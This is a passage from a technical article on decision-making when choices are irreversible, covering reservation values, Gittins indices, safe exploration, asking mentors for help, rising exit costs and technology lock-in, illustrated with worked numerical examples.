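The first box has a reservation value of 12, because half of (14 − 12) is 1. The second has a reservation value of 13, because a fifth of (18 − 13) is 1. The agent opens boxes in order of reservation value, highest first, and stops when it has a reward higher than the reservation value of every remaining box. The agent needs only one calculation per box.

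The reservation value depends on how good a box can be, not on how bad it can be, because the agent doesn't have to keep a bad reward. Suppose a pilot study would reveal B's type for certain, but running it would reduce the agent's reward by the equivalent of 0.1 a step forever. B's reservation value is then 0.7, since half of (0.9 − 0.7) is 0.1, and it would still be 0.7 if a bad B gave no reward. This is higher than A's value of 0.5, so the agent should run the study. It would then expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 a step, compared with 0.55 for entering B without the study.

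The rule can fail if the agent may take a box without opening it. Suppose the study of B costs 0.18 instead. B's reservation value is then 0.54, still more than A's 0.5, so under the rule the agent studies B first. That yields 0.70 − 0.18 = 0.52, but entering B unseen would have yielded 0.55. Scully and Terenin treat optional inspection as one of the problems where the rule is no longer exactly optimal. The rule also assumes that the contents of one box provide no information about another, which is false for two steel processes that depend on the same ore.

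*Sequential Search with Planning* (2026) describes a searcher who plans how many boxes to open and pays to change the plan. Being able to extend the search is worth most early on, while many boxes remain. That value shrinks as the search continues and is zero at the last box.

### The Gittins index and why final doors defeat it

The reservation value is a special case of the Gittins index, which John Gittins and a colleague introduced in 1974 for the multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and learns about an arm from the rewards it gives. An arm's Gittins index is the fixed reward per step that makes two choices equally good for the agent: taking the fixed reward from the start, or trying the arm first with the option to switch to the fixed reward at any time. An agent that discounts future rewards does best by always choosing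 the arm with the highest index.

Suppose the agent could enter and leave B freely, and that its first reward there revealed B's type. With γ = 0.95, the index λ of B satisfies

λ = 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × λ),

because the agent earns 0.55 on average in the first step, then keeps B if it is good and switches to λ if it is bad. The solution is about 0.87. A's index is just its reward, 0.5. The agent should therefore try B at once, and would do so even if A gave 0.8.

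If both doors are final, B is worth only 0.55 to an agent that has to commit now, and an agent that followed the index would get stuck in a bad B half the time. The difference between 0.87 and 0.55 comes entirely from the freedom to leave. The hub also violates a second assumption of the bandit problem, that an arm gives no information and doesn't change while the agent isn't using it. At the hub, the agent learns about B without being in it.

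### Why an agent should not commit when switching is free

An agent using an explore-then-commit strategy tests its options for a while, then stays with the one that did best. A company with two versions of its website might show each to half its visitors for a week, then keep the one that earned more. Garivier and colleagues prove that this strategy is a mistake for an agent that can switch freely in a simple setting with two options, normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, and a known total number of steps T.

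They compare three kinds of strategy. The first tests each option a fixed number of times and then commits. The second tests the options in turn and commits once it has enough evidence, and it can use Wald's test if the gap between the two averages is known. The third never commits and bases each choice on all the results so far. For long horizons, the leading term in the regret of the best strategy of each kind is a constant times ln T divided by the gap, where T is the number of steps. The table gives this term for a gap of 0.2 and a million steps.

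| Strategy | Regret if the agent knows the gap | Regret if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a fixed time, then commit | 276 | No reasonable choice of test length |
| Test until confident, then commit | 69 | 276 |
| Never commit | 35 | 138 |

Committing doubles the regret whether or not the agent knows the gap. An agent that plans to commit has to use both options equally while testing, so half of its test steps go to the worse one. An agent that never commits can use the better-looking option most of the time. It learns that option's average very accurately just by using it, and needs only occasional trials of the other to check that it isn't better. It can also switch if the early results were misleading.

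Testing until confident and then committing did very well over short horizons in simulations with a gap of 0.2, each repeated 400,000 times. Even strategies given the gap in advance did better only when the horizon was much longer than 250 steps. The penalty for committing can also be smaller when there are more options. With ten options, nine of them equally bad, the known guarantee for a good explore-then-commit strategy is only about a third above the lowest possible regret. Garivier and colleagues conjecture, however, that the penalty is still close to a factor of two when two of the options are much better than all the others.

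Committing can still be worthwhile even if it doubles regret. With an unknown gap of 0.2, it reduces reward by about 138 units over a million steps, or 0.00014 a step. If running two versions of the website costs more than that, the company should choose one and close the other. The result is a reason not to commit unless doing so has some other benefit. It doesn't help an agent whose choice is final, because such an agent can't keep switching between A and B.

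### When discarded options cannot come back

An agent may also be unable to return to an option after dropping it. Farias and Madan (2011) study this constraint in *The Irrevocable Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, where a decision maker uses several options at once. Their example is a fashion retailer with more designs than shelf space. It can replace a design that sells badly, but wants to avoid bringing old designs back. The Gittins index is not optimal when the decision maker uses several options at once, so they propose a different rule.

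Their rule ranks designs by the ratio of their expected earnings to the number of weeks they are likely to need on the shelf, and the retailer starts with those at the top. Each week the retailer keeps each design or drops it for good, and replaces any it drops with the next on the list. The rule earns at least an eighth of what the best policy would earn if dropped designs could be brought back, provided that each extra week on the shelf adds, on average, no more to a design's earnings than the week before. Products with an unknown but fixed popularity satisfy this condition.

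The rule usually does far better than an eighth. In an earlier version of the paper, *Irrevocable Multi-Armed Bandit Policies*, Farias and Madan (2008) simulated problems with 100 or 500 products, shelf space for 10 to 100 of them, and seasons of 25 or 40 periods. The rule earned between 87% and 94% of an upper limit on what any policy could earn. Even the best policy may fall short of that limit, so the true loss is probably smaller than the 6% to 13% gap. The rule did slightly better in longer seasons, when the retailer could wait for more evidence before dropping a product, and slightly worse when the products' popularity was more uncertain.

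These results are encouraging for an agent that discards options, but entering B is different. A retailer that wrongly drops a good design loses one product out of hundreds and can still try others, whereas an agent that wrongly enters B loses every other option at once. Nothing in the retailer's problem limits that loss, which could be as large as the difference between the best regime and the worst.

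### When the world changes

If B can switch between good and bad, old signals go out of date, and the agent's belief drifts back towards the fraction of time B is good in the long run. Suppose B switches about once every 20 steps and is good half the time. An agent that is 94% sure B is good will be only 66% sure after ten steps without a new signal, and 56% sure after twenty.

In *When and what to learn in a changing world*, Barilla (2025) studies how often an agent should buy new information when it acts continuously, can change its action at any time, and never observes its rewards. Each purchase has a fixed cost plus a variable cost that rises with how certain the agent wants to become. Barilla proves that under the best policy, the agent eventually either stops learning for good or settles into a cycle, buying information at regular intervals whenever its certainty has fallen to a set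 level.

In some environments, the agent's initial belief determines whether it ever gathers information. An agent that starts out well informed keeps refreshing its knowledge forever, while an otherwise identical agent that starts out too uncertain never buys any information. Barilla calls the range of beliefs where the agent never buys a "trap region". The uncertain agent is right not to buy, because information would have some value to it, but too little to justify the initial cost of joining the cycle of refreshing.

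In an application to investing, uninformed investors may hold only a safe asset forever, while informed ones keep up with the market and earn more from risky assets. The uninformed investors could buy risky assets at any time, and they don't only because learning isn't worth the cost. If the fixed cost of information is negligible, they don't get stuck this way. A subsidy that covered the first purchase could also get them to switch, since they would then have a reason to keep learning.

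A changing world also affects how much confidence an agent can carry over from one decision to the next. Barendregt and colleagues model an animal that repeatedly chooses between two food patches. It can take more observations before each choice, and the better patch may change between choices. Suppose the animal is 94% sure it chose the better patch and then finds food, a signal that is right 90% of the time. It would begin the next decision 99% sure if the patches never swapped, but only 89% sure if they swap 10% of the time.

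An animal could decide when to stop observing and choose a patch by maximising either its total reward or what it learns about the patches. In a comparison of these two rules, maximising reward earned slightly more on average, but maximising learning gave more consistent results. An animal that could starve after a few bad choices might reasonably prefer the second rule.

### Temporary commitments

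An agent may also commit for a while when nothing forces it to, because thinking takes time. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a program chooses a routine, such as walking to a door, and follows it until it ends. Researchers call these routines options, a term unrelated to option value. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, points out that under the usual method a program can't change course partway through a routine, even if the routine proves a poor choice in the states it reaches.

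Longer routines save on deliberation. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) assumes that each choice of a new routine costs a fixed amount η and that following a routine costs nothing extra. If the routine continues after each step with probability κ, the average cost of deliberation is

(1 − γκ) × η

per step. With η = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 1 if the program chooses again at every step, 0.11 if κ is 0.9, and 0.02 if κ is 0.99. If deliberation were the only cost, the program should never end a routine.

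The opposing problem is that plans go out of date. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, combines the two problems in a single measure, the "commitment loss", and calculates when routines should end. It considers two sources of error. The program may have learned its model of the world from limited data, so small errors build up as the routine goes on. Or something in the world may change during the routine, and the program can't observe it until the routine ends.

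A simple calculation illustrates the balance. Suppose deliberation costs 1, and the loss from an outdated plan is zero in the first step and grows by 0.02 with each step after that. A routine of n steps then costs

1/n + 0.01 × (n − 1)

per step on average. This is lowest at 10 steps, where it is 0.19. If errors grew four times as fast, the best length would be 5 steps. If deliberation cost four times as much, it would be 20.

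The best commitment length may also differ from state to state. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) describes a program that learns a separate switching cost for each combination of state and routine, instead of using a single fixed η. In *When to Re-Commit*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) study the same balance in programs that plan from images and text. They define "commitment depth" as the number of actions a program carries out before it looks again, and note that most current systems fix this number in advance.

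All these calculations assume that the program can choose again when a routine ends. If a routine might lead through a door with no way back, following an outdated plan could do more harm than wasting a few steps, and deliberating less is rarely worth that risk. In the hub, the agent could safely commit to a ten-step routine of walking and collecting signals, but the routine should end before the door so that the agent can use its latest count to decide whether to go through.

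## Regions that can only be judged by entering them

So far, the agent could collect signals about region B while it waited in the hub. Now suppose there are no signals, and the agent learns whether B is good or bad only from its first reward there, when it can no longer leave. The agent then gains nothing by waiting, so it should choose a door at once. A steel company is in this position if no other firm has tried the new process and it could learn nothing about a full-sized plant from a pilot plant.

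The agent has to gamble, because neither choice guarantees low regret. Choosing A loses 0.4 a step if B is good, and choosing B loses 0.3 a step if B is bad, so at even odds B is better on average. To minimize its worst-case expected regret, the agent should choose at random, taking B with probability 4/7 and A with probability 3/7. It then loses about 0.17 a step on average whether B is good or bad, which adds up to about 171 after 1,000 steps and 171,000 after a million.

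Baumann and colleagues describe a similar problem for their delivery robot, which might be working in a small town or a big city. The risk of destruction differs between the two, and the policy with the best average across them may be wrong for both. They want the robot to learn a policy for the place it is in, but it can do that only if it finds out where it is before taking a fatal risk.

### Heaven or Hell

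Plaut and colleagues call the extreme version of this problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to a high reward forever and another to a low reward forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which.

No algorithm can guarantee low regret when an agent must choose between regions that it can't judge without entering and can't leave afterwards. Suppose one door leads to Heaven, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to Hell, which gives 0. Heaven is behind the left door in one environment and behind the right door in another. The agent sees the same things in both before it chooses, so it goes left with the same probability q in both. Its expected regret over the next T steps is (1 − q)T in the first environment and qT in the second. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more.

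A cleverer algorithm would not help, because the proof uses only the fact that the two environments look the same until it is too late to switch. Prior knowledge improves the odds, but expected regret still grows in proportion to T unless the agent is certain. For example, an agent whose 90% confidence that the left door is better is well calibrated should take that door, and will lose 0.1T on average.

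*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible environments. In one, action A gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while action B leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The agent learns which environment it is in from its first action, but if it picks that action at random, it has a 50% chance of being trapped in the zero-reward state.

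Some planners face the same difficulty because they predict too little. Chowdhury and colleagues prove this for planners that predict only the average result of an action. Such a planner cannot distinguish an environment where crossing the ice is always safe from one where the robot falls through half the time, if the average prediction is the same. In their thin-ice problem, it loses 10 blocks of time if it crosses when the ice is weak, and 10 if it takes the detour when the ice is sound. Under the paper's assumptions, a planner that considers the possible outcomes separately loses nothing in either case. This trap is avoidable, unlike the one in Heaven or Hell, where the missing information doesn't exist until the agent has chosen.

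### How learning theorists usually avoid the problem

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning depend on an assumption that rules out Heaven or Hell. The simplest such assumption is that the agent is reset to the start after every episode. If an episode lasts 100 steps, an agent that chooses the wrong door loses at most 100 steps of reward, and it can try the other door in the next episode.

Without resets, even a small risk at each step of entering a state with no way back becomes a near certainty over time. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) calculates that if this risk is at least ε at every step, the chance of having avoided all such states after t steps is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. For a risk of one in a thousand, the bound is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000.

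An agent can also request a reset. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a robot arm may push an object out of reach, and the agent can then ask a person to put it back. The method assumes that the best policy stays among states connected to the starting state. A person could take an agent out of B if B turned out to be bad, but the assumption excludes environments where the best regime can only be reached by an irreversible move.

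Theorists who want to do without resets often assume that the environment is communicating, which makes every mistake recoverable.

The remaining option is to change how the agent is scored. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) studied agents that should eventually do well in a very wide range of environments. At each moment, they measure the gap between the best expected future reward still available, given everything that has happened, and the expected future reward of the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its average over time does.

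*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proved that no agent in its setting can meet a strong standard, which requires the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best achievable to shrink to zero. It also proved that, under certain kinds of discounting, some agents meet a weaker standard, which requires only that the gap's average over time shrink to zero, though no computer could run these agents. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later proved that an agent that explores at random and looks only a bounded distance ahead meets the strong standard with probability 1.

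An agent stuck in Hell fully meets both standards, just as an agent stuck in a bad B has no regret by the weaker standard described earlier. These results don't contradict the proof above, because they measure something else.

A newer measure, γ-regret, works the same way. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, define it as the sum over all steps of

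(1 − γ) × V*(current state) − reward received,

where V* is the best discounted total from the state the agent is in. Suppose the agent enters B and B is bad. On the step when it chooses, the best available score is 0.5 and it gets 0.2, for a loss of 0.3. From then on the best available is 0.2, so it loses nothing more. Its γ-regret stays at 0.3 forever, while its ordinary regret keeps growing.

Zamir and colleagues point out that this feature allows guarantees without assumptions about the environment's structure, and show that when an environment is communicating, a bound on γ-regret can be turned into a bound on ordinary regret. The measure is mathematically sound, but it gives almost no weight to the decision to commit, which affects how agents behave as well as how they score. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for this kind of scoring in general environments eventually enter every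 trap they encounter, because they keep trying everything.

### States that may not be reachable at all

An agent can also fail to learn because it keeps looking for a region that doesn't exist. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, observe that designers often list states that no policy can reach. In the video game Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall from below, a wall with a hole only in its middle is a valid picture but can never arise from a full wall. In a standard test problem where a taxi picks up passengers, 100 of the 500 listed states are unreachable.

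Many learning algorithms are optimistic, meaning they treat a state they have never seen as if it gave the highest possible reward, so that the agent tries to reach it. If the state is unreachable, the agent never stops trying. In the taxi problem, the regret of a well-known optimistic algorithm grew in proportion to the number of steps.

Fruit and colleagues fix this by letting the agent give up for a while. At step t, the agent treats a move to an unseen state as impossible if it has tried the action more than about √(t/SA) times without seeing that move, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, the limit is 22 tries after 10,000 steps and 224 after a million. Because the limit keeps rising, the agent returns to each abandoned action from time to time. Unlike the exit tests described earlier, the method does not require a known minimum probability,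 and its regret over T steps grows roughly with √T.

Fruit and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve a much better rate. In their example, the agent starts in a state x where one action gives a reward of 0.5 a step. The other action gives 0 but may lead, with probability ε on each try, to a state y that gives 1 a step. If y is unreachable, every try loses 0.5, so an agent whose regret grows only with ln T can make only about ln T tries. But if ε is 0.01, the agent needs 100 tries on average to find y. An agent that makes ln T tries needs about 10⁴³ steps to reach 100, while one that makes √T tries needs 10,000. No algorithm can have logarithmic regret when y is unreachable and also find y in a reasonable time whenever it is reachable. Fruit and colleagues choose to find y and accept the higher regret.

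The method's guarantee extends to multichain environments (those with several maximal components) only if the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The hub doesn't meet this condition because neither A nor B has a way back. The method therefore keeps an agent from trying to reach places that don't exist, but it doesn't prevent the agent from entering a trap.

### Looking inside with a simulator

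If the agent can't enter a region safely, it needs to learn about it some other way. With an accurate simulator, it could place a copy of itself in B, observe the first reward and restart. One simulated visit would be enough to raise its average to 0.70 a step.

Larger problems need more samples. In their 2024 paper, Zurek and Chen assume that the agent knows the rewards and can ask the simulator for a random next state from any state and action. They show that the number of samples needed to find a good policy is of the order of

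SA(B + H) / ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The symbols mean the following:

- **S and A** are the numbers of states and actions.
- **ε** is the loss in long-run average reward that the agent will tolerate.
- **H** is the largest difference between head starts. A state's head start is the total reward gained or lost on the way to the long-run average. For example, a state that is 20 unrewarded steps away from a region giving 0.9 a step is 18 behind a state inside that region.
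- **B** (unrelated to region B) is the longest time, on average, that any simple policy can spend passing through states before it settles into those it will keep visiting.

With 10 states, 2 actions, B + H = 100 and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the formula gives 200,000 samples. Halving the tolerated loss quadruples this number. Zurek and Chen also prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

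B matters because a slow trap looks like a good regime. In one example, an action gives a reward of 1 per step but has a small chance on each step, say one in a thousand, of leading to a state that gives 0 forever. The alternative gives 0.5 per step forever. Every head start is the same, so H is zero, but an agent needs about a thousand samples of the first action before it is likely to see the danger. Even an agent that knows the probabilities will choose the slow trap if its discount factor is below about 0.999.

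The agent also has to know roughly how large B + H is to tell when it has sampled enough. Zurek and Chen prove that in general it cannot learn this from the samples. For any fixed number of samples, there are two four-state environments that the agent can't reliably tell apart, although H is 1 in one and arbitrarily large in the other.

The larger difficulty is getting an accurate simulator. Kosoy mentions spacecraft and surgery as cases where a simulation would leave out important details of the physical world. A company that could simulate a full-sized steel plant exactly would already know most of what it wanted to learn by building one.

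### Going only where there is a way back

People learning a dangerous skill usually make sure they can get back to safety. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the examples of a beginner who flies a model helicopter just above the ground and a skier who avoids a valley with no lift. The paper applies the same idea to a learning agent, which explores as much as it can using only δ-safe policies. A policy is δ-safe if the agent, when recalled at a random time, can get home with probability at least δ.

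They show why three simpler rules fail:

- **A list of safe states or actions.** Whether an action is acceptable can depend on how often the agent uses it. If an action has a 2% chance of stranding the agent, using it once leaves a 98% chance of getting home, but using it 35 times leaves only 49%.
- **A requirement that some way back exists.** In one example, the way home is through an upper exit in one environment and a lower exit in another, and the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. A route certainly exists, but the agent can't rely on finding it. The rule therefore has to ask for one return policy that works often enough across all the environments the agent considers possible.
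- **A check against average probabilities.** A policy can be unsafe in the environments the agent believes in and still look safe in a model that averages them. Chowdhury and colleagues' planner fails for a similar reason.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. This condition uses the average transition probabilities but subtracts a penalty for every transition the agent is unsure about. Their method first finds the best way home from each state, then the most informative exploration policy that satisfies the condition. It may exclude some safe policies, but every policy it allows is δ-safe if the agent's beliefs are right.

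This works only if the agent can learn something about a place before going there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) makes that possible by assuming that nearby ground is similar. In a simulation of a rover on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, the program explored more than 80% of the ground it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater. A version that checked each step for danger but not for a way back soon reached a spot from which it had no safe path to its next target.

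The rule works poorly in the hub. Both doors are final, so an agent that must be almost certain of getting home stays in the hub and earns 0.4 a step, although A would certainly give it 0.5. The rule treats every irreversible step as dangerous, even when the agent knows that the other side is better. If B had the climb from the earlier map, the agent could enter B at any safety level, because it would be sure to get home eventually and the rule ignores what the agent would lose by leaving.

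### Asking an advisor

In Kosoy's method, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The advisor must be what Kosoy calls "sane": in every state, they avoid any action that would permanently lower the best long-run average, and they take a long-run optimal action with at least some small probability.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. It then works as follows:

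1. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief, and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action can't be a trap, and the agent takes it.
3. If the action fails this check, the agent lets the advisor act.
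4. It updates its belief from what it sees, including the advisor's choices, and drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

Suppose the agent is in the hub and plans to enter B. A sane advisor would never enter B if it were bad, so the agent hands the decision to the advisor. The advisor may wait for a while, since waiting doesn't lower the long-run average, but eventually goes through the right door. If the advisor takes the best action at least 10% of the time, this takes at most 10 steps on average.

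Kosoy's guarantee is for an agent with a discount factor γ, whose effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. Regret grows at most as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of decisions the agent hands over grows as the horizon to the power 1/4. Ignoring constants, lengthening the horizon from 10,000 steps to 100 million raises regret from 1,000 to one million and requests for help from 10 to 100, so regret per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The constants grow by a factor of about 32 when the number of hypotheses is ten times larger.

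The agent can do much better than its advisor. When no action is a trap, even an advisor who acts at random counts as sane, so copying the advisor would be a poor strategy.

Maillard and colleagues (2019) published a related method in which the agent asks for trial runs from its current state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the method's regret and number of trial runs can both grow in proportion to the number of steps in the worst case, because both depend on how bad an irreversible action can be.

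### Learning when to ask

Both methods need a finite number of states, so that the agent could eventually ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues argue that in the real world an agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice. It therefore has to judge when a new state is similar enough to an old one that it needn't ask.

In their model, the agent knows nothing about the environment, nobody resets it, and it never observes its rewards. At any step it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and follow their own paths. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1, so this measure counts the full loss from the commitment.

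The paper's main assumption, called local generalization, is that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. Each state is a list of n measurements, and the extra risk from using the mentor's answer for another state is at most a constant L times the distance between the two. In the paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the agent would need a different set of measurements, in which those two spots were far apart.

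Similarity alone isn't enough to let an agent avoid catastrophe while rarely asking its mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues (2024) prove that, in general, an agent that rarely asks can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The mentor's rule must also be simple enough to learn from examples in an ordinary setting where mistakes are harmless.

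For example, suppose a robot meets many slopes that it may not be able to climb back up, and rates each one's steepness from 0 to 1. The mentor turns back from any slope steeper than some limit, and the robot knows that the limit is one of 32 values. The robot predicts whether the mentor will turn back at each slope. If it always makes the prediction that most of the remaining values support, each mistake rules out at least half of them, so it makes at most 5 mistakes.

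The agent builds on a learner of this kind. At each new slope, it works out what the learner would do. If the mentor has already chosen that action on a slope close enough to this one, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor and follows the answer. It also asks at random moments to give the learner examples. For a run of 10,000 steps with one measurement, "close enough" means within 0.01, and the agent asks at random about 1,000 times.

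The proof builds up the guarantee in three stages, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions:

1. **From constant feedback to occasional feedback.** If the learner gets an answer on only one step in ten, it makes up to ten times as many mistakes over the whole run. In the example, 5 mistakes become 50.
2. **From mistakes to catastrophes.** The check for similar slopes makes each mistake small. With L = 1, a mistake adds at most 0.01 to the chance of catastrophe, so 50 mistakes add at most 0.5.
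3. **From catastrophes to reward.** At worst, a catastrophe loses the reward of the entire run. An extra catastrophe risk of 0.5 therefore means a regret of at most about half of the maximum total reward.

A limit of 0.5 is almost useless, but the limit falls for longer runs because the agent adjusts its settings to their length. Over 100 million steps, it asks at random a million times and requires earlier slopes to be within 0.0001. The learner makes up to 500 mistakes, which together add at most 0.05 to the chance of catastrophe. Over a trillion steps, that limit is 0.005.

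Avoiding catastrophe doesn't usually guarantee a good reward, since an agent that waits in the hub forever is safe but earns little. The final stage can still go from safety to good reward because the agent never sees how much risk it is running, so the safety guarantee has to hold for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the similarity assumption. The agent must therefore end up in much the same states as the mentor would, including the good ones.

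Plaut and colleagues describe both regret and queries as sublinear in T, the number of steps, meaning that each shrinks towards zero as a share of T. The total number of queries still grows, from about a thousand in 10,000 steps to about a million in 100 million.

How fast these shares shrink depends heavily on n, the number of measurements that describe a state. Regret and queries both grow with T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

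| Measurements per state | Exponent of T | Share of steps after a million steps | Steps until the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 0.83 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 5 | 0.92 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 0.95 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The growth is so steep because the agent has to cover the whole space of possible states with examples. A hundred evenly spaced slopes cover one measurement to within 0.01, but ten measurements would need 100¹⁰ examples. A camera image has thousands of measurements, so the guarantee is of no practical use to a robot that relies on one unless something compresses the image to a few that matter. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that collecting examples in advance could considerably reduce the number of questions. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, but reliably recognising unfamiliar situations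 is still an unsolved problem in machine learning.

### When the mentor is wrong or missing

In the hub, asking is worthwhile only if the mentor knows enough about B. If the mentor picks the right door with probability q, an agent that follows them averages 0.35 + 0.35q a step. With a mentor who is right 80% of the time, the agent averages 0.63, the same as with one signal before discounting. If the mentor is right less than about 57% of the time, the agent would do better to ignore them and enter B.

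Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes mistakes, but their agent learns to repeat them. If the mentor always chooses A, an agent that does the same has no regret by their measure, even though it loses 0.4 per step when B is good. Kosoy's agent can do better than its advisor, but only because the conditions on the advisor are so strict. The advisor has to avoid missed opportunities as well as disasters. If B is good, entering A permanently lowers the best long-run average, so an advisor who prefers A doesn't count as sane.

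Kosoy acknowledged this problem in an earlier version of the work, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017). That post allows for "corrupt" states, where neither the advisor nor the reward can be trusted, as long as the advisor knows how to stay out of them. Kosoy concedes that even this weaker requirement is unrealistic for humans, since it assumes someone who can already avoid every catastrophe.

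Sometimes no mentor exists because nobody has been inside the region. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might then learn from bad experiences that stop short of disaster, as a person becomes more careful about food after surviving serious food poisoning. They leave this as an open problem, and the approach would help only where small accidents resemble large ones.

An agent without a mentor could refuse to enter any unknown region. In the hub it would take A, which is the right choice if the chance that B is good is below 3/7. At even odds, refusing loses only 0.05 a step on average. But if a good B gave 5 a step instead of 0.9, entering would average 2.6 a step and refusing would lose 2.1. Because the rule ignores how good the unknown region might be, its losses are largest when exploring is most valuable.

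When many agents face the same doors, only one has to enter B without knowing its reward. Once it reports that reward, the others can choose with full knowledge. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that waits one step for the report scores 0.685, compared with 0.55 for the agent that goes first. Each agent therefore prefers to wait, but if they all wait, none of them learns anything about B.

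## Commitments that grow harder to leave over time

An agent that has to enter region B to learn what it is like risks less if it can leave, even at a penalty. Suppose one step in B reveals whether B is good or bad, and the agent can then leave for A with an exit penalty of x. We measure x on the same scale as the scores, so with a discount factor of 0.95, an exit penalty of 0.1 equals a single loss of 2 units of reward.

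The agent earns 0.55 on average in its first step. After that it gets 0.9 if B is good and 0.5 − x if B is bad, so entering B is worth

0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.5 − x)) = 0.6925 − 0.475x.

If the agent can leave B without penalty, it scores 0.6925, almost as much as the 0.70 it would score if it knew B's type in advance. The score falls as the penalty x rises, until x reaches 0.3 (a one-time loss of 6 units), which equals the gain from moving from a bad B to A. Above that, the agent stays in B even if B is bad, and entering B is worth 0.55, the same as when leaving was impossible.

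The agent also needs less evidence before entering B if it can leave easily. If it receives signals at the hub, it should still enter B at once when x is below about 0.06, but if it could never leave B, it should wait until it has seen two more good signals than bad ones.

### When the exit cost rises

A steel company that opened a new plant last month can still go back to its old furnaces. Five years later, it may have scrapped the old furnaces, retrained the workers and signed long contracts for a different kind of ore.

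Suppose the exit cost starts at zero and rises by 0.05 with each step the agent spends in B, and that rewards in B vary so much that the agent needs several steps to recognise a bad B. The table compares this rising cost with a fixed exit cost of 0.05.

| Steps needed to recognise a bad B | Score if x stays at 0.05 | Score if x rises by 0.05 a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| 2 | 0.663 | 0.640 |
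| 3 | 0.657 | 0.614 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.591 |
| 6 | 0.642 | 0.550 |

Slow learning does little harm when the exit cost is fixed. When the exit cost rises over time, an agent that needs six or more steps to learn that B is bad gains nothing from being able to leave, because by then the exit cost is at least as large as the benefit of leaving.

### When other people make the same choice

A commitment can become harder to leave because of what others do. A railway gives up more by changing its track gauge if all the connecting railways use the old gauge. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

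*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the standard model. Two technologies, also called A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Each customer picks the technology that is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good. Half of the customers belong to group R, which naturally prefers A, and half to group S, which naturally prefers B. If n_A customers have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, the payoffs are as follows.

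| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Group R | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| Group S | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

The numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adopter adds. A customer from group S chooses A despite preferring B when

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s,

and a customer from group R chooses B when

n_A − n_B < (b_R − a_R) / r.

If group S prefers B by 3 units and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to an option's value, group S switches once A's lead passes 30 adopters. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead keeps growing.

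Until then, A's lead goes up or down by one with each customer, like a running count of heads minus tails. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this lead as the state of a Markov chain with two absorbing ends. These are bottom components, as defined earlier, which the market can enter but not leave. If group R prefers A by 3 units as well, the market reaches one end after about 960 customers on average, and each technology is equally likely to win. A chance lead of 10 for A raises its probability of winning to about two-thirds.

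This result requires increasing returns. An earlier version of the paper, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, shows that if adoption leaves a technology's value unchanged or reduces it, each technology's market share approaches half, whatever order the customers arrive in.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all customers are alike, A is worth 10 to the first of them and gains 0.1 with each adopter, and B is worth 8 and gains 0.3. The first customer chooses A because it is worth more at the time, and every later customer does the same for the same reason. After 100 customers A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 38 if they had all chosen it.

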